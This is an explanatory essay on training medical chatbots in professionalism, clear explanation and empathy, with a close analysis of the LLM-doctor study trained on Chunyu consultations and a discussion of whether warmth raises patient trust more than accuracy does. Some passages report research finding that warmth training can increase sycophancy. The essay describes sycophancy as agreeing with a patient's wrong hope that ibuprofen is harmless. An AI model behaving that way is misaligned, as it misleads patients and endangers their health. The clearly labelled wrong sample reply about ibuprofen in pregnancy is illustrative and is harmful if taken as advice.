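# Training medical AI in professionalism, clear explanation and empathy, and whether warmth raises patient trust more than accuracy does

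## What professionalism, clear explanation, empathy and trust mean here

Many people now ask chatbots about a symptom or a new prescription. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write from a vast amount of text. Developers want them to give accurate medical information, and some also want them to behave like a good clinician, who asks questions before advising, explains things so that a patient can follow, and responds kindly to fear. One way to teach this is to train a model further on records of real consultations, as Wang, Zhao and Sun (2023) did in *Customizing Large Language Models for Business Context*, using conversations from a Chinese online platform. But a kind manner may lead patients to trust an answer whether or not it is right, and training for kindness may make the answers less accurate.

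Take an invented case. A woman is thirty weeks pregnant, her back hurts and she has hardly slept. She writes to a medical chatbot that she is frightened of harming the baby, and asks if she can take ibuprofen. She might get any of these four replies:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | I'm sorry you had such a rough night, and it makes sense to be worried. Please leave the ibuprofen: this late in pregnancy it can harm the baby's circulation. Paracetamol is the usual choice. | I'm sorry you had such a rough night, and it makes sense to be worried. You can take the ibuprofen: at the normal dose it is safe right through pregnancy. |
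| Plain | Do not take ibuprofen. This late in pregnancy it can harm the baby's circulation. Paracetamol is the usual choice. | You can take ibuprofen. At the normal dose it is safe right through pregnancy. |

Only the manner changes within a column, and only the advice changes within a row. The woman can see the manner at a glance but cannot tell whether the advice is right, which is why she asked.

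### Three skills that overlap

Wang and colleagues drew three skills from the literature on medical practice: professionalism, explainability and emotional support. Emotional support includes expressed empathy, reassurance and listening.

Professionalism is the hardest of these terms to define. Birden, Glass and colleagues, in *Defining professionalism in medical education* (2013), found 195 papers on how to define it but no overarching concept among them. Wilkinson, Wade and Knock, in their review *A Blueprint to Assess Professionalism* (2009), sorted the definitions into five clusters: ethical practice, dealings with patients and those close to them, dealings with colleagues, reliability, and a commitment to maintaining competence. Punctuality and teamwork mean little for a chatbot, but it can still conduct a consultation properly by gathering information first and by showing competence,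 honesty, respect and confidentiality. An observer can check some of this directly. For example, the General Medical Council, the UK regulator, tells doctors in its standards, *Good medical practice*, to ask what other treatments a patient is using, including over-the-counter medicines, and to check that anything new is compatible. Even the warm, correct reply falls short of that standard, because it suggests paracetamol without asking whether the woman already takes a cold remedy that contains it.

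"Explainability" here means how clearly a clinician or a model explains a condition and its treatment to a patient. In AI research it usually means the study of how a model arrives at its output. The behaviour to look for is checking that the patient has understood, which the General Medical Council also asks of doctors. Clarity depends partly on the listener. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some patients need simple language and several rounds of explanation, while others find the simple version frustrating. An explanation can also be clear but false, like the plain, wrong reply about ibuprofen. In its standard, the Council asks for information that is both clear and accurate.

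*The influence of personal and environmental factors on professionalism in medical education* defines empathy as understanding the patient's perspective and communicating that understanding. Written text shows only the communication, so the term "expressed empathy" refers to wording that recognises and responds to a patient's feelings, whether or not the speaker feels anything. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a paper on medical advice from language models, looks for two kinds of expressed empathy, which can occur separately: explicit support ("I'm sorry you had such a rough night") and validation, which treats the emotion as understandable ("it makes sense to be worried").

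These skills overlap. In Wilkinson and colleagues' table of definitions of professionalism, 11 of the 16 sources mention empathy, caring, compassion or rapport. Clear communication is included less consistently. The same table has no separate entry for clear explanation, and *Scoping Review of frequently highlighted attributes of Medical Professionalism* found communication in 5 of 11 articles on how medical schools foster professionalism. The Canadian framework described in *Developing medical professionalism in future doctors* lists "communicator" and "professional" as different roles. Wang and colleagues, however, define professionalism to include respect, empathy and clarity. Under a definition this broad, kinder wording alone can raise a transcript's professionalism score.

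### Warmth and competence

Warmth is broader than expressed empathy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define it as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They list expressions of empathy as one source of that impression, along with inclusive pronouns, an informal register and validating language. For example, "Good question, let's sort this out together" is warm but expresses no empathy.

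Validating language needs care because it can go from acknowledging a patient's feeling to endorsing a claim. Telling the woman that her fear makes sense is expressed empathy, but telling her she is right that ibuprofen is harmless, because she seems to hope so, is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's view even when it is wrong. The General Medical Council makes a similar distinction in its standards for doctors, saying that kindness does not mean agreeing to every request or holding back unwelcome information.

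Ibrahim and colleagues take their definition of warmth from the stereotype content model in social psychology, which holds that people judge one another on two main dimensions. Warmth is whether someone means to help or harm them, and competence is whether that person could carry out the intention. Either could raise trust, since a patient has reason to doubt advice about painkillers from a kind neighbour who knows no pharmacology, or from an expert with a product to sell. In *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care*, an interview study, patients with osteoarthritis gave both kinds of reason, saying that a clinician who came across as knowledgeable, empathic, kind and respectful would help them to trust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people judge the warmth of AI systems as well.

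A reply can seem competent to a reader without being accurate, though. "At the normal dose it is safe right through pregnancy" sounds knowledgeable whether or not it is true. Patients can see warmth in the reply itself, but accuracy can raise their trust only to the extent that they can detect it, from background knowledge, from the reasons given or by checking elsewhere. So comparing how warmth and accuracy affect trust partly tests how well lay people spot medical errors.

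### Trusting an answer and acting on it

"Trust" covers several things that a study can measure separately. Perceived trust is how far a person says they trust an answer, usually on a rating scale. Wang and colleagues report a "trustworthiness" score, but it measures perceived trust, because consumers read consultations as if they were the patient and rated them from 0 to 100. Such ratings cannot establish whether an answer deserves trust, which depends above all on its accuracy.

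Reliance is whether the person then follows the answer, checks it or ignores it. The closest concept in ordinary medicine is adherence, the extent to which a patient's behaviour matches the recommendations agreed with a clinician. Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners' communication and patient adherence to treatment*, note that about half of patients do not take long-term treatment for chronic conditions as prescribed. Some of these patients presumably trust their doctors. People can also follow advice they doubt because they have no other advice available.

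Trust discrimination is how much more a person trusts or follows correct answers than incorrect ones. It is zero for someone who believes every answer or no answers. Measuring it requires both correct and incorrect answers.

### What better communication does for patients of human clinicians

*Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) pooled 47 studies of trust in human clinicians, with 34,817 participants. It reports correlations on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Trust correlated strongly with satisfaction (0.57), but only weakly with health behaviours that patients reported themselves, such as taking medication (0.14). It had virtually no correlation with objective measures such as blood pressure (−0.02). Trust and satisfaction are both opinions of the same care, often collected together, so some of the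 correlation between them may come from a single favourable impression that influenced both ratings.

Randomised trials can provide stronger evidence about cause, and they find small effects. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) combined seven trials and found that empathic consultations improved pain, anxiety and satisfaction by 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average patient in the empathic group did better than about 57% of the comparison group. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* covered only health outcomes such as blood pressure and pain scores, excluding satisfaction and adherence. Across 13 trials, the effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant.

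The evidence linking physicians' communication to patients' adherence has become less consistent. Zolnierek and DiMatteo, in *Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment* (2009), found a 19% higher risk of non-adherence among patients whose physicians communicated poorly. Training physicians in communication multiplied the odds of adherence by 1.62. Keshtkar and colleagues, who searched for studies from 2014 onward, found a similar association in eight surveys taken at a single point in time (a correlation of 0.35). The six randomised trials they included were inconclusive, with an average gain of 0.42 standard deviations, a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.93 and very low certainty. These trials do not overturn the earlier result, because four of them tested pharmacists, whereas the 2009 analysis covered only physicians, and the confidence interval is compatible with both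 a useful effect and none. But they suggest caution about the surveys, because patients who already take their tablets faithfully may also think better of their doctors.

So patients reliably think well of their care when clinicians have a good manner, and that manner seems to improve their health a little. The reviews compare better communication with ordinary communication, but they do not compare right advice with wrong advice. A clinician's kindness may be harmless, or helpful, mainly because sound advice usually comes with it.

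### How a model acquires a manner

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model that already writes fluently on example inputs paired with desired responses. For a patient's message x and a desired response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens, which makes the desired response more probable. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Wang and colleagues used, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a large grid of weights W, it adds two thin grids, B and A, and the model computes with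 W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many.

Both methods train manner and medical content together. They raise the probability of a comforting phrase in the same way as that of a stated dose, so examples chosen for their kindness also teach the model whatever medical claims they contain. Developers have to test whether a model can learn the kindness and keep its accuracy.

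### Two ways to read the question

The question "Does warmth raise trust more than accuracy does?" can mean either whether warmth adds more to trust than correctness does, or whether warmth makes patients worse at telling correct replies from wrong ones. The answers can differ. Suppose patients rate their trust in the four ibuprofen replies from 0 to 100. They give the plain replies 60 when correct and 50 when wrong, and the warm ones 75 and 65. Warmth adds 15 points and correctness adds only 10, so warmth raises trust more. But correct replies score 10 points higher than wrong ones whether they are plain or warm, so warmth has not made these patients any worse at telling the two apart.

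Suppose a different group rates its trust in the plain replies at 70 for the correct one and 40 for the wrong one, and in the warm replies at 72 and 58. Correctness adds 22 points on average, while warmth adds only 10. But warmth also shrinks the gap between right and wrong from 30 points to 14, because it raises trust mostly in the wrong answer. This second pattern looks worse for patient safety, but the first could also do harm, since raising trust in a wrong answer from 50 to 65 may persuade some people to take the tablet.

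## Selecting exemplary doctor-patient dialogues and training on them

To train a model in these skills, a developer needs examples of them. Online consultation platforms hold millions of written conversations between doctors and patients, but some of the doctors were hurried or careless. In *GPT-doctor*, Wang, Zhao and Sun (2023) had one AI model pick out the better conversations and trained another on them. They posted the preprint in December 2023, later revised and renamed it, and presented a version at an information-systems conference (Wang, Zhao and Sun, 2024). The revised paper calls the trained model the LLM-doctor. Far stronger models have since replaced both models they used, but anyone who trains on dialogues still faces the same choices.

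### From 1.5 million consultations to 262,482

The conversations came from Chunyu Doctor, a Chinese platform that reported 150 million users in May 2022 and more than 660,000 doctors from public hospitals. Wang and colleagues collected over 1.5 million consultations. Typically, the doctor asks about the problem, offers a tentative diagnosis and then suggests treatment.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored each record out of 100 on professionalism, explainability and emotional support. Wang and colleagues kept what they call the "upper 50%" of records, 262,482 conversations, as training examples. They report that scores for all three skills were significantly higher after selection (p < 0.001). But discarding low-scoring records always raises the average, so the increase is not evidence that GPT-4's scores were accurate.

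Read plainly, the "upper 50%" of 1.5 million records would be 750,000, but 262,482 is only about 17.5%. Perhaps a record had to be in the top half on every skill. If the three scores were independent, ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5% of records would pass, and if they all ranked the records identically, 50% would. A share of 17.5% lies between these, so it fits this rule if the scores were positively correlated. Wang and colleagues do not state the rule, so this is an inference.

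If the scores follow bell curves and every pair of skills has the same correlation ρ, the proportion of records in the top half on all three skills is 1/8 + (3/4π) arcsin ρ. For that proportion to be 17.5%, ρ would have to be about 0.21. That seems low for three scores that one judge gave to the same transcript, especially as the paper's definition of professionalism already includes empathy and clarity. With a correlation of 0.8, about 35% would have passed. Wang and colleagues may instead have scored only about 525,000 records, perhaps to save money, and kept the half with the best average, since 262,482 is half of 524,964.

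The two rules favour different doctors. Suppose the cut-off is 80, and a doctor scores 70 for professionalism, 75 for explainability and 98 for emotional support. This doctor passes if the scores are averaged, because the average is 81, but fails if each score must reach 80. Averaging lets a high score for emotional support make up for a low one for professionalism. Publishing the rule and the scoring prompt would show how the doctors were selected, but the paper includes neither.

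### The training run

Besides dialogues, Wang and colleagues also trained on 88,449 question-and-answer pairs about diseases, from the health-information site Dingxiang Doctor, and 88,163 about medicines. They made the medicine pairs from the leaflets of 23,513 products in Menet, a pharmaceutical database. One pair shown in the paper is relevant to the pregnant woman with back pain, since it lists pregnancy among the contraindications of sustained-release ibuprofen tablets.

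Wang and colleagues started from Baichuan2-13B-Chat, an openly available Chinese chat model with 13 billion weights. In this kind of training, the input is usually a consultation up to some point and the desired response is what the doctor wrote next, so the model can learn when doctors ask another question as well as how they word it. Wang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation to train a small set of added weights for four epochs, or passes through the data, which took 60 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors. Each update used 16 examples of up to 1,024 tokens each, with a learning rate (which scales the size of the update) of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If every conversation and every pair counts as one example, the run took roughly 110,000 updates.

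Adding the question-and-answer pairs restored most of the accuracy that the model lost when trained on dialogues alone. In a test reported only in the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues asked the model 20,000 questions about diseases and medicines at each stage, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The original model got 97.0% right. After training on the Chunyu dialogues alone, it got 56.6% right overall and 44.3% right on questions about medicines. Adding the pairs raised the overall score to 89.7%.

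Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to forgetting, a known effect in which further training overwrites what a model had learned. Some of the fall may instead reflect a change of style, because the dialogues also taught the model to write much shorter messages, and a short answer about contraindications can leave out items that the marker expects. The recovery is probably weaker than it looks, because the test questions came from the same pairs that the final model trained on, and Wang and colleagues do not mention holding any back. Even with that advantage, the final model made more than three times as many errors as the original (10.3% against 3.0%). A developer could separate lost knowledge from brevity by using questions from another source and having doctors mark a sample of the answers.

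Neither version of the paper shows whether GPT-4's selection helped, because neither includes a model trained on unselected dialogues. To test this, researchers could train the same base model on 262,482 randomly drawn Chunyu records, with the same pairs and settings, and ask doctors and patients to compare the two models without knowing which was which.

### Whether an AI judge can pick out good consultations

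For selection, only the order of the records matters. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 scored the trained model's consultations roughly 8 to 15 points higher than human raters did, but adding ten points to every record leaves the top half unchanged. Selection suffers when a judge ranks records wrongly, so the relevant measure is the correlation between its scores and human ones. Wang and colleagues do not report this correlation for their records, but others have since measured it on similar tasks, with very different results.

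*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) covers the task closest to sorting doctors' transcripts. GPT-5.4 scored transcripts of practice consultations, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human rating, compared with 0.63 to 0.83 between individual human raters and their colleagues. Its correlation was 0.67 for empathy but 0.43 for being explicit, which is probably the skill nearest to clear explanation. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a test on 859 text counselling sessions in which GPT-4, using detailed scoring guidelines and a step that extracted evidence from the session, reached a correlation of about 0.50 with human experts. Across the models tested, detailed guidelines raised the average correlation by about 24%.

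Other results are much lower. In *RECAP* (Srinivasan, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), five AI models rated 100 replies to invented cancer patients, and their ratings had correlations of 0.09 to 0.26 with those of two oncology fellows. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two chatbots that help decide how urgently a patient needs emergency care. Across 40 cases, the average correlation between GPT-5.2 and clinicians was about 0.19.

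These correlations give a rough estimate of how well each judge would select dialogues. If the judge's scores and the human scores follow bell curves with correlation r, the share of the judge's top half that is also in the humans' top half is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, compared with 50% for random selection.

| What the AI judge scored | Correlation with human raters | Share of its top half also in the humans' top half |
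|---|---|---|
| Practice consultations, overall | 0.76 | 77% |
| Practice consultations, empathy only | 0.67 | 73% |
| Practice consultations, being explicit only | 0.43 | 64% |
| Text counselling sessions | about 0.50 | 67% |
| Output of two emergency-care chatbots | about 0.19 | 56% |
| Replies to invented cancer patients | 0.09 to 0.26 | 53% to 58% |

A low figure does not always mean a poor judge. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, the two fellows barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.09 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, clinicians gave one of the chatbots an average of 5.75 out of 6, which left little variation to rank. Consultations by thousands of doctors on Chunyu probably vary more, so their differences should be easier to see. GPT-4 could probably tell a curt doctor from a considerate one there, but its choices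 near the cut-off may have been close to random.

An AI judge that agrees with experts may still disagree with patients. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts, crowdworkers and AI models rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a personal problem. The AI judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another (median kappas of 0.60 and 0.58). Agreement was highest on behaviour visible in the text, such as encouraging someone to say more (0.86), and lowest on dismissing someone's emotions (0.17). But in the one set of conversations where the people seeking support also gave ratings, the experts' median agreement with them was only 0.11. Untrained crowdworkers came closer, at 0.33, although Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers and support seekers may both simply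 rate generously.

Heerschap and colleagues found a similar split in medicine. Clinicians' and non-clinicians' ratings of the same patient-facing messages correlated at 0.13 for one chatbot and −0.12 for the other, though there were only two non-clinicians. So even a judge that matches the experts may select consultations that patients would not have chosen. Chunyu's own satisfaction figures are little help, because with 98% satisfied they barely distinguish one consultation from another. To check this, a developer would have to show a sample of records to recent patients and compare their ranking with the judge's.

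Length and polish could both distort an AI judge's ranking of the dialogues. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites one study that found AI judges biased towards longer answers, and another that used scoring instructions written for each item and found no such bias. The evidence on polish comes from *EmplifAI* (2026), which presents a set of Japanese medical dialogues. Its AI judge gave near-perfect marks to dialogues written by a GPT model, while crowdworkers' averages ranged from 3.87 to 4.57 out of 5 on seven measures. For most of the other models, the judge's scores followed the human ones.

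Developers can test whether length or politeness alone raises a record's score by padding some records with polite filler, leaving the medical content unchanged, and scoring them again. Comparing the lengths of selected and rejected records is not enough, because a doctor who asks six questions writes more than one who asks none and deserves a higher score.

### Wrong advice in kind consultations

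Wang and colleagues describe no separate check on accuracy when they chose the dialogues, though GPT-4 may have marked doctors down for errors it noticed, since professionalism includes competence. The warm but wrong reply about ibuprofen would score well on emotional support and clarity, and could easily end up among the role models. When Wang and colleagues later asked doctors to rate a sample of Chunyu consultations, accuracy averaged 76 out of 100, so the source probably contains some doubtful advice.

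The most direct check is a human audit. Doctors in the relevant specialty would read a random sample of selected and rejected records, without knowing which were which, and mark any serious errors. Including the rejected records would show whether the selected ones are any safer. An audit can only put an upper limit on the likely error rate. If doctors read 300 selected records and find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by 300), but 1% of 262,482 conversations is still about 2,600.

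Removing the errors would require checking every record, and an AI judge would have to do most of the checking. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of model-written answers to patients' questions about their eyes, is somewhat encouraging. Its AI judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist on accuracy (kappa 0.79) more than a trainee ophthalmologist did (0.66). On completeness, the judge's agreement fell to 0.44, below the trainee's 0.57, so a filter like this might catch false statements more reliably than omissions, such as a doctor's failure to ask what else the patient takes. Consultations are also harder to check than answers to general questions, because a diagnosis can be wrong for reasons that aren't in the transcript, such as a lump that the doctor had no way to feel.

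Wang and colleagues could have built a partial filter from their medicine pairs, which cover contraindications. Software could flag any conversation in which a doctor recommends a medicine that the leaflet rules out for that patient. Doctors sometimes depart from a leaflet for good reason, so a person should review flagged conversations before anyone deletes them.

### Copied habits and missing endings

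A model trained on doctors' conversations picks up their habits, good or bad. Wang and colleagues measured this in the first version of their paper, with GPT-4 playing the patients. Before training, the model's average message length differed from the doctors' by about 170 words. Training on the dialogues cut the difference to 30, while training on question-and-answer pairs barely changed it. The difference in the number of exchanges shrank much less, from 5.7 to 4.9. Short messages are easy to read on a phone, but they leave less room for explanation or comfort.

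Doctors may not be the best teachers of expressed empathy. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared clinicians with language models in a simulated psychiatric hospital. Human experts scored higher than the best models on interviewing professionalism (4.25 against 3.72) but much lower on expressed empathy (1.22 against 2.16). Training on doctors' dialogues could therefore make a model better at taking a history but worse at expressing empathy. The revised paper on the LLM-doctor offers slight evidence of this. GPT-4 classed the original model as respectful and patient in all of its consultations, and the trained model in 96.9%.

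Selecting for emotional support should counteract this, but only if the chosen doctors express more of it than the model already does. A developer can check this before training by having the original model reply to the same patients and scoring its replies with the same prompt. If the model scores higher than the doctors on emotional support, training on their dialogues is unlikely to improve its emotional support.

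Relying on one platform also brings in local norms. Chunyu's doctors write in Chinese to patients they cannot examine, and the medicine pairs came from a Chinese database. Clinicians in another country could test the model and mark advice that does not fit their practice.

The 1,024-token limit can remove the ends of longer consultations from training, which nobody would notice from reading the original records. Training software often cuts off text beyond the limit, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how theirs handled longer consultations. For example, a consultation with 24 messages of 50 tokens each has 1,200 tokens. If the software cuts the end, it removes the last three messages and part of the one before, which are likely to contain the treatment advice and the warning signs to watch for. GPT-4 presumably scored whole records, so a doctor could qualify as a role model because of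 a careful, kind ending that was left out of the training.

The trained model recommended patient-specific treatment less often than doctors did, in 87.4% of consultations against 96.5%. Training records that were cut off before the end could produce a gap like that, but so could ordinary errors in imitation. The developer can check whether truncation is a plausible cause by counting how many records exceed the length limit and how many of those lose their treatment advice. If it is, the developer can split long consultations into overlapping pieces or raise the limit, which requires more memory.

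## What the dialogue-trained model achieved with patients and doctors

To test the trained model, Wang and colleagues built a consultation website and recruited 2,000 people in China who said they felt unwell and needed a doctor. Half consulted the trained model and half the untuned base model. For comparison with human doctors, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 past consultations from Chunyu, with a similar mix of medical departments. Doctors from prominent Chinese hospitals rated each record for professionalism and accuracy. Consumers recruited online read the records as if they were the patient and rated satisfaction and trustworthiness. At least three people rated each record on each measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

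| | Raters | Base model | Trained model | Human doctors | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | Doctors | 67.78 | 75.70 | 77.98 | 7.92 |
| Accuracy | Doctors | 63.17 | 74.18 | 76.01 | 11.01 |
| Satisfaction | Consumers | 56.24 | 72.19 | 77.86 | 15.95 |
| Trustworthiness | Consumers | 56.68 | 72.30 | 77.82 | 15.62 |

The trained model scored higher than the base model on all four ratings (p < 0.001 for each). It still scored lower than the human doctors, by 1.83 points on accuracy (p = 0.019) and 5.52 on trustworthiness (p < 0.001). Wang and colleagues do not report assigning patients to the two models at random, but the departments were similar and the differences are large, so the training as a whole very probably made this model better at consultations.

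The trained model may be weaker in some specialties than its average scores suggest. In the first version of the paper, its overall score matched or beat that of a comparable human doctor in 64% of internal-medicine consultations but only 23% of psychiatric ones. It is unclear whether people or GPT-4 gave those scores. The revised paper has no separate figure for psychiatry, where emotional support presumably matters a great deal.

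### Comparing the rise in trust with the rise in accuracy

Consumers scored trust, which rose by 15.62 points, and doctors scored accuracy, which rose by 11.01. The two groups may use a 100-point scale differently and may want different things from a reply, so the larger gain in trust may not mean that the training improved the model's manner more than its medicine. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients gave near-maximum trust scores to answers that a model had rephrased, while experts rated those answers no higher than physicians' own.

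The doctors' ratings left less room for improvement. The base model started 12.84 points below the human doctors on accuracy and 21.14 points below them on trust. Training closed 86% of the accuracy gap and 74% of the trust gap, so accuracy improved more relative to its initial gap.

Another way to allow for different use of the scale is to compare each gain with the usual spread of the scores. Multiplying a reported t-statistic by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records for the two models, gives the gain in standard deviations. Wang and colleagues report the t-statistics by department:

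| Department | Accuracy gain, points | Trust gain, points | Accuracy gain, standard deviations | Trust gain, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 10.1 | 18.2 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Surgery | 9.4 | 14.2 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Head, neck and vision | 7.1 | 12.9 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Other departments | 17.1 | 14.1 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

In surgery, for example, trust rose by more points than accuracy. But consumers' trust scores were spread almost twice as widely as doctors' accuracy scores, so accuracy rose more in standard deviations. Trust rose more than accuracy in both points and standard deviations only in internal medicine.

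The accuracy scores for "other departments" look odd because their implied standard deviation is about 37, compared with 9 to 11 elsewhere. Perhaps doctors rated fewer of these records than the totals suggest, or someone entered missing ratings as zeros. Leaving this group out lowers the overall gain in accuracy from 11.0 points to 9.4 and raises the gain in trust from 15.6 to 16.0.

Even if one group of people had given every rating, the study could not have separated the effects of manner and substance, because the training changed both at once. Similarly, a reader who trusts the warm, correct reply about ibuprofen more than the plain, wrong one could be responding to its warmth or its accuracy. Separating the two effects requires experiments that vary warmth alone.

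### What changed in the consultations

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 answer nine yes-or-no questions about each of the 3,000 records. One was whether the doctor asked about the patient's condition before making any diagnosis or recommendation. The table shows how often the answer was yes.

| Feature of the record | Base model | Trained model | Human doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions first | 6.2% | 94.7% | 89.2% |
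| More than one round of exchange | 20.5% | 93.0% | 95.7% |
| Targeted diagnosis | 14.1% | 72.3% | 82.6% |
| Targeted treatment advice | 42.7% | 87.4% | 96.5% |
| Clear response | 33.8% | 95.0% | 90.6% |
| Human-like style | 2.3% | 91.0% | 95.6% |
| Medical terms | 63.6% | 78.5% | 90.8% |
| Logical reasoning | 89.3% | 87.7% | 92.9% |
| Respect and patience | 100% | 96.9% | 98.9% |

Consumers trusted the base model least, by a wide margin, even though GPT-4 rated it respectful and patient in every record. Courtesy was therefore not enough to earn their trust, and the base model's low scores cannot be put down to rudeness or impatience.

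Warmth in the broader sense remains a possible explanation. A yes-or-no label cannot distinguish a polite reply from a very kind one, and the base model had already reached the maximum. The "human-like style" label, which rose from 2.3% to 91%, may also capture some warmth, because Ibrahim and colleagues list an informal register as one of the cues for it. None of the nine questions was directly about expressed empathy or reassurance.

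The base model typically gave one long, generic answer, and the conversation usually ended there. If a pregnant woman asked about back pain, such a model might list the common causes, describe several painkillers and recommend seeing a doctor. The trained model would be more likely to ask how many weeks pregnant she is and whether she has other symptoms, then give advice for her case, a difference patients can notice without knowing any pharmacology.

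Asking questions before giving advice probably made the advice more accurate as well. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information with follow-up questions or a minimum number of turns. The researchers counted a result as accurate if the model's five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant had received from a healthcare provider. Accuracy was 27.57% higher on average in the four interviewing versions, and each of them beat the user-led version. Two of the four used standard history-taking questions and two let the model choose its own, but the accuracy of the two pairs did not differ significantly (77.51% and 72.07%, p = 0.235).

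Asking questions first, one of the two features that changed most in Wang and colleagues' model, can improve diagnosis when only the prompt is changed. It may also raise trust directly, since questions show patients that someone is paying attention. If so, some of the gain in trust came from better medical practice that patients could see, and can't be attributed to warmth or accuracy alone.

The doctors' ratings are harder to explain. Professionalism rose by only 7.92 points, the smallest gain of the four, even though gathering information first is part of professional conduct. The base model scored 67.78 for professionalism despite asking first in only 6.2% of its consultations. The doctors may have given it credit for courtesy and logical reasoning, on which it already did well.

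Wang and colleagues also had five doctors consult with research assistants playing invented patients. Editing the trained model's drafts saved the doctors an average of 53.16% of their time, compared with 19.31% for the base model's drafts. Each doctor saw the same invented patient in all three conditions (unaided, with the base model and with the trained model), so if the unaided consultation came first, familiarity with the case may explain part of the saving.

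### Which features predicted the ratings

To find out which features went with high scores, Wang and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It also gives each feature an importance score, which reflects how much the trees relied on that feature. The top predictors, in order, were:

| Rating | Top predictors |
|---|---|
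| Accuracy | Targeted diagnosis, medical terms, asking first, several rounds, targeted treatment |
| Professionalism | Human-like style, asking first, logical reasoning, several rounds, medical terms |
| Satisfaction | Targeted treatment, respect and patience, clarity, medical terms |
| Trustworthiness | Clarity, several rounds, targeted diagnosis, targeted treatment, medical terms |

Respect and patience ranked second for satisfaction but were not among the top five predictors of trust. Clarity ranked first for trust but was not on the list for accuracy. This fits the idea that consumers judge an answer by what they can see in it. But diagnosis and treatment were also on the list for trust, so consumers seem to respond to medical content too, or at least to content that sounds specific to the patient.

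These rankings do not show that changing a feature would change the rating. Wang and colleagues pooled the records from all three sources, and several features nearly identify a record's source. For example, a record without a human-like style almost certainly came from the base model. Such a feature will help predict any rating on which the base model did badly, even if the cause was something else, such as the length of its replies. Several features are also correlated, so a tree that has already split the records on one gains little from splitting on another. The relative importance assigned to asking first and having several rounds may therefore be partly arbitrary.

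An importance score also does not show whether a feature is associated with higher or lower satisfaction. For example, only about 42 of the 3,000 records lacked respect and patience. Of these, 31 came from the trained model, 11 from human doctors, and none from the base model, which had the lowest satisfaction. In the pooled data, then, every record that lacked them came from one of the two sources with higher satisfaction. Readers may well have disliked those 42 consultations, but the ranking alone cannot establish that.

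Repeating the analysis on the trained model's 1,000 records alone would remove the differences between sources. A stronger test would be to edit one feature at a time, for example by making an unclear reply clear without changing its advice, and ask new readers to rate both versions.

### What the design leaves open

The benefit of selecting dialogues for soft skills is unknown because the study had no comparison model trained on unselected dialogues. The human records give some reason to doubt that benefit. Wang and colleagues describe these records as a random draw within each department and do not mention choosing them for soft skills, yet the doctors asked questions first in 89.2% of them, wrote clearly in 90.6% and showed respect in 98.9%. A model trained on ordinary Chunyu consultations would probably have learned most of the same habits.

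Nobody rated explainability or emotional support as an outcome, although these were two of the three skills the training was meant to teach. GPT-4's labels for clarity and respect are the nearest substitutes. The clarity labels improved greatly, which suggests that the model learned to explain itself better, or at least more briefly. In the drafting experiment, doctors called the base model's replies verbose and the trained model's occasionally too brief. There is no comparable evidence that emotional support improved.

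Doctors scored accuracy from the transcript alone, with no examination or later diagnosis to check the advice against. They might have given low scores to vague replies that contained no false statements, and the base model seldom committed to a diagnosis. Targeted diagnosis was the strongest predictor of accuracy scores, which is consistent with this explanation. Part of the 11-point gain may therefore reflect more specific advice rather than fewer errors.

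The people who rated trust were only imagining themselves as the patient. They had no pain to make them impatient and no decision to make afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed poorly with the people who had sought support, so an observer's rating may not match the patient's. Wang and colleagues had 2,000 patients on their website but report no ratings from them and did not measure whether anyone followed the advice.

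Every record has an accuracy score from doctors and a trust score from consumers, so the researchers could still check whether consumers placed less trust in the trained model's less accurate consultations. Equally high trust in the more and less accurate consultations would be a serious safety concern. The researchers report only averages, from which this can't be determined.

Wang and colleagues introduced the website to patients as a new online doctor platform so that opinions about AI would not affect the comparison with human doctors. Patients learned only on the closing page that an AI model had written the replies and that they should consult a human doctor for medical guidance. Anyone who closed the window early would have missed both messages.

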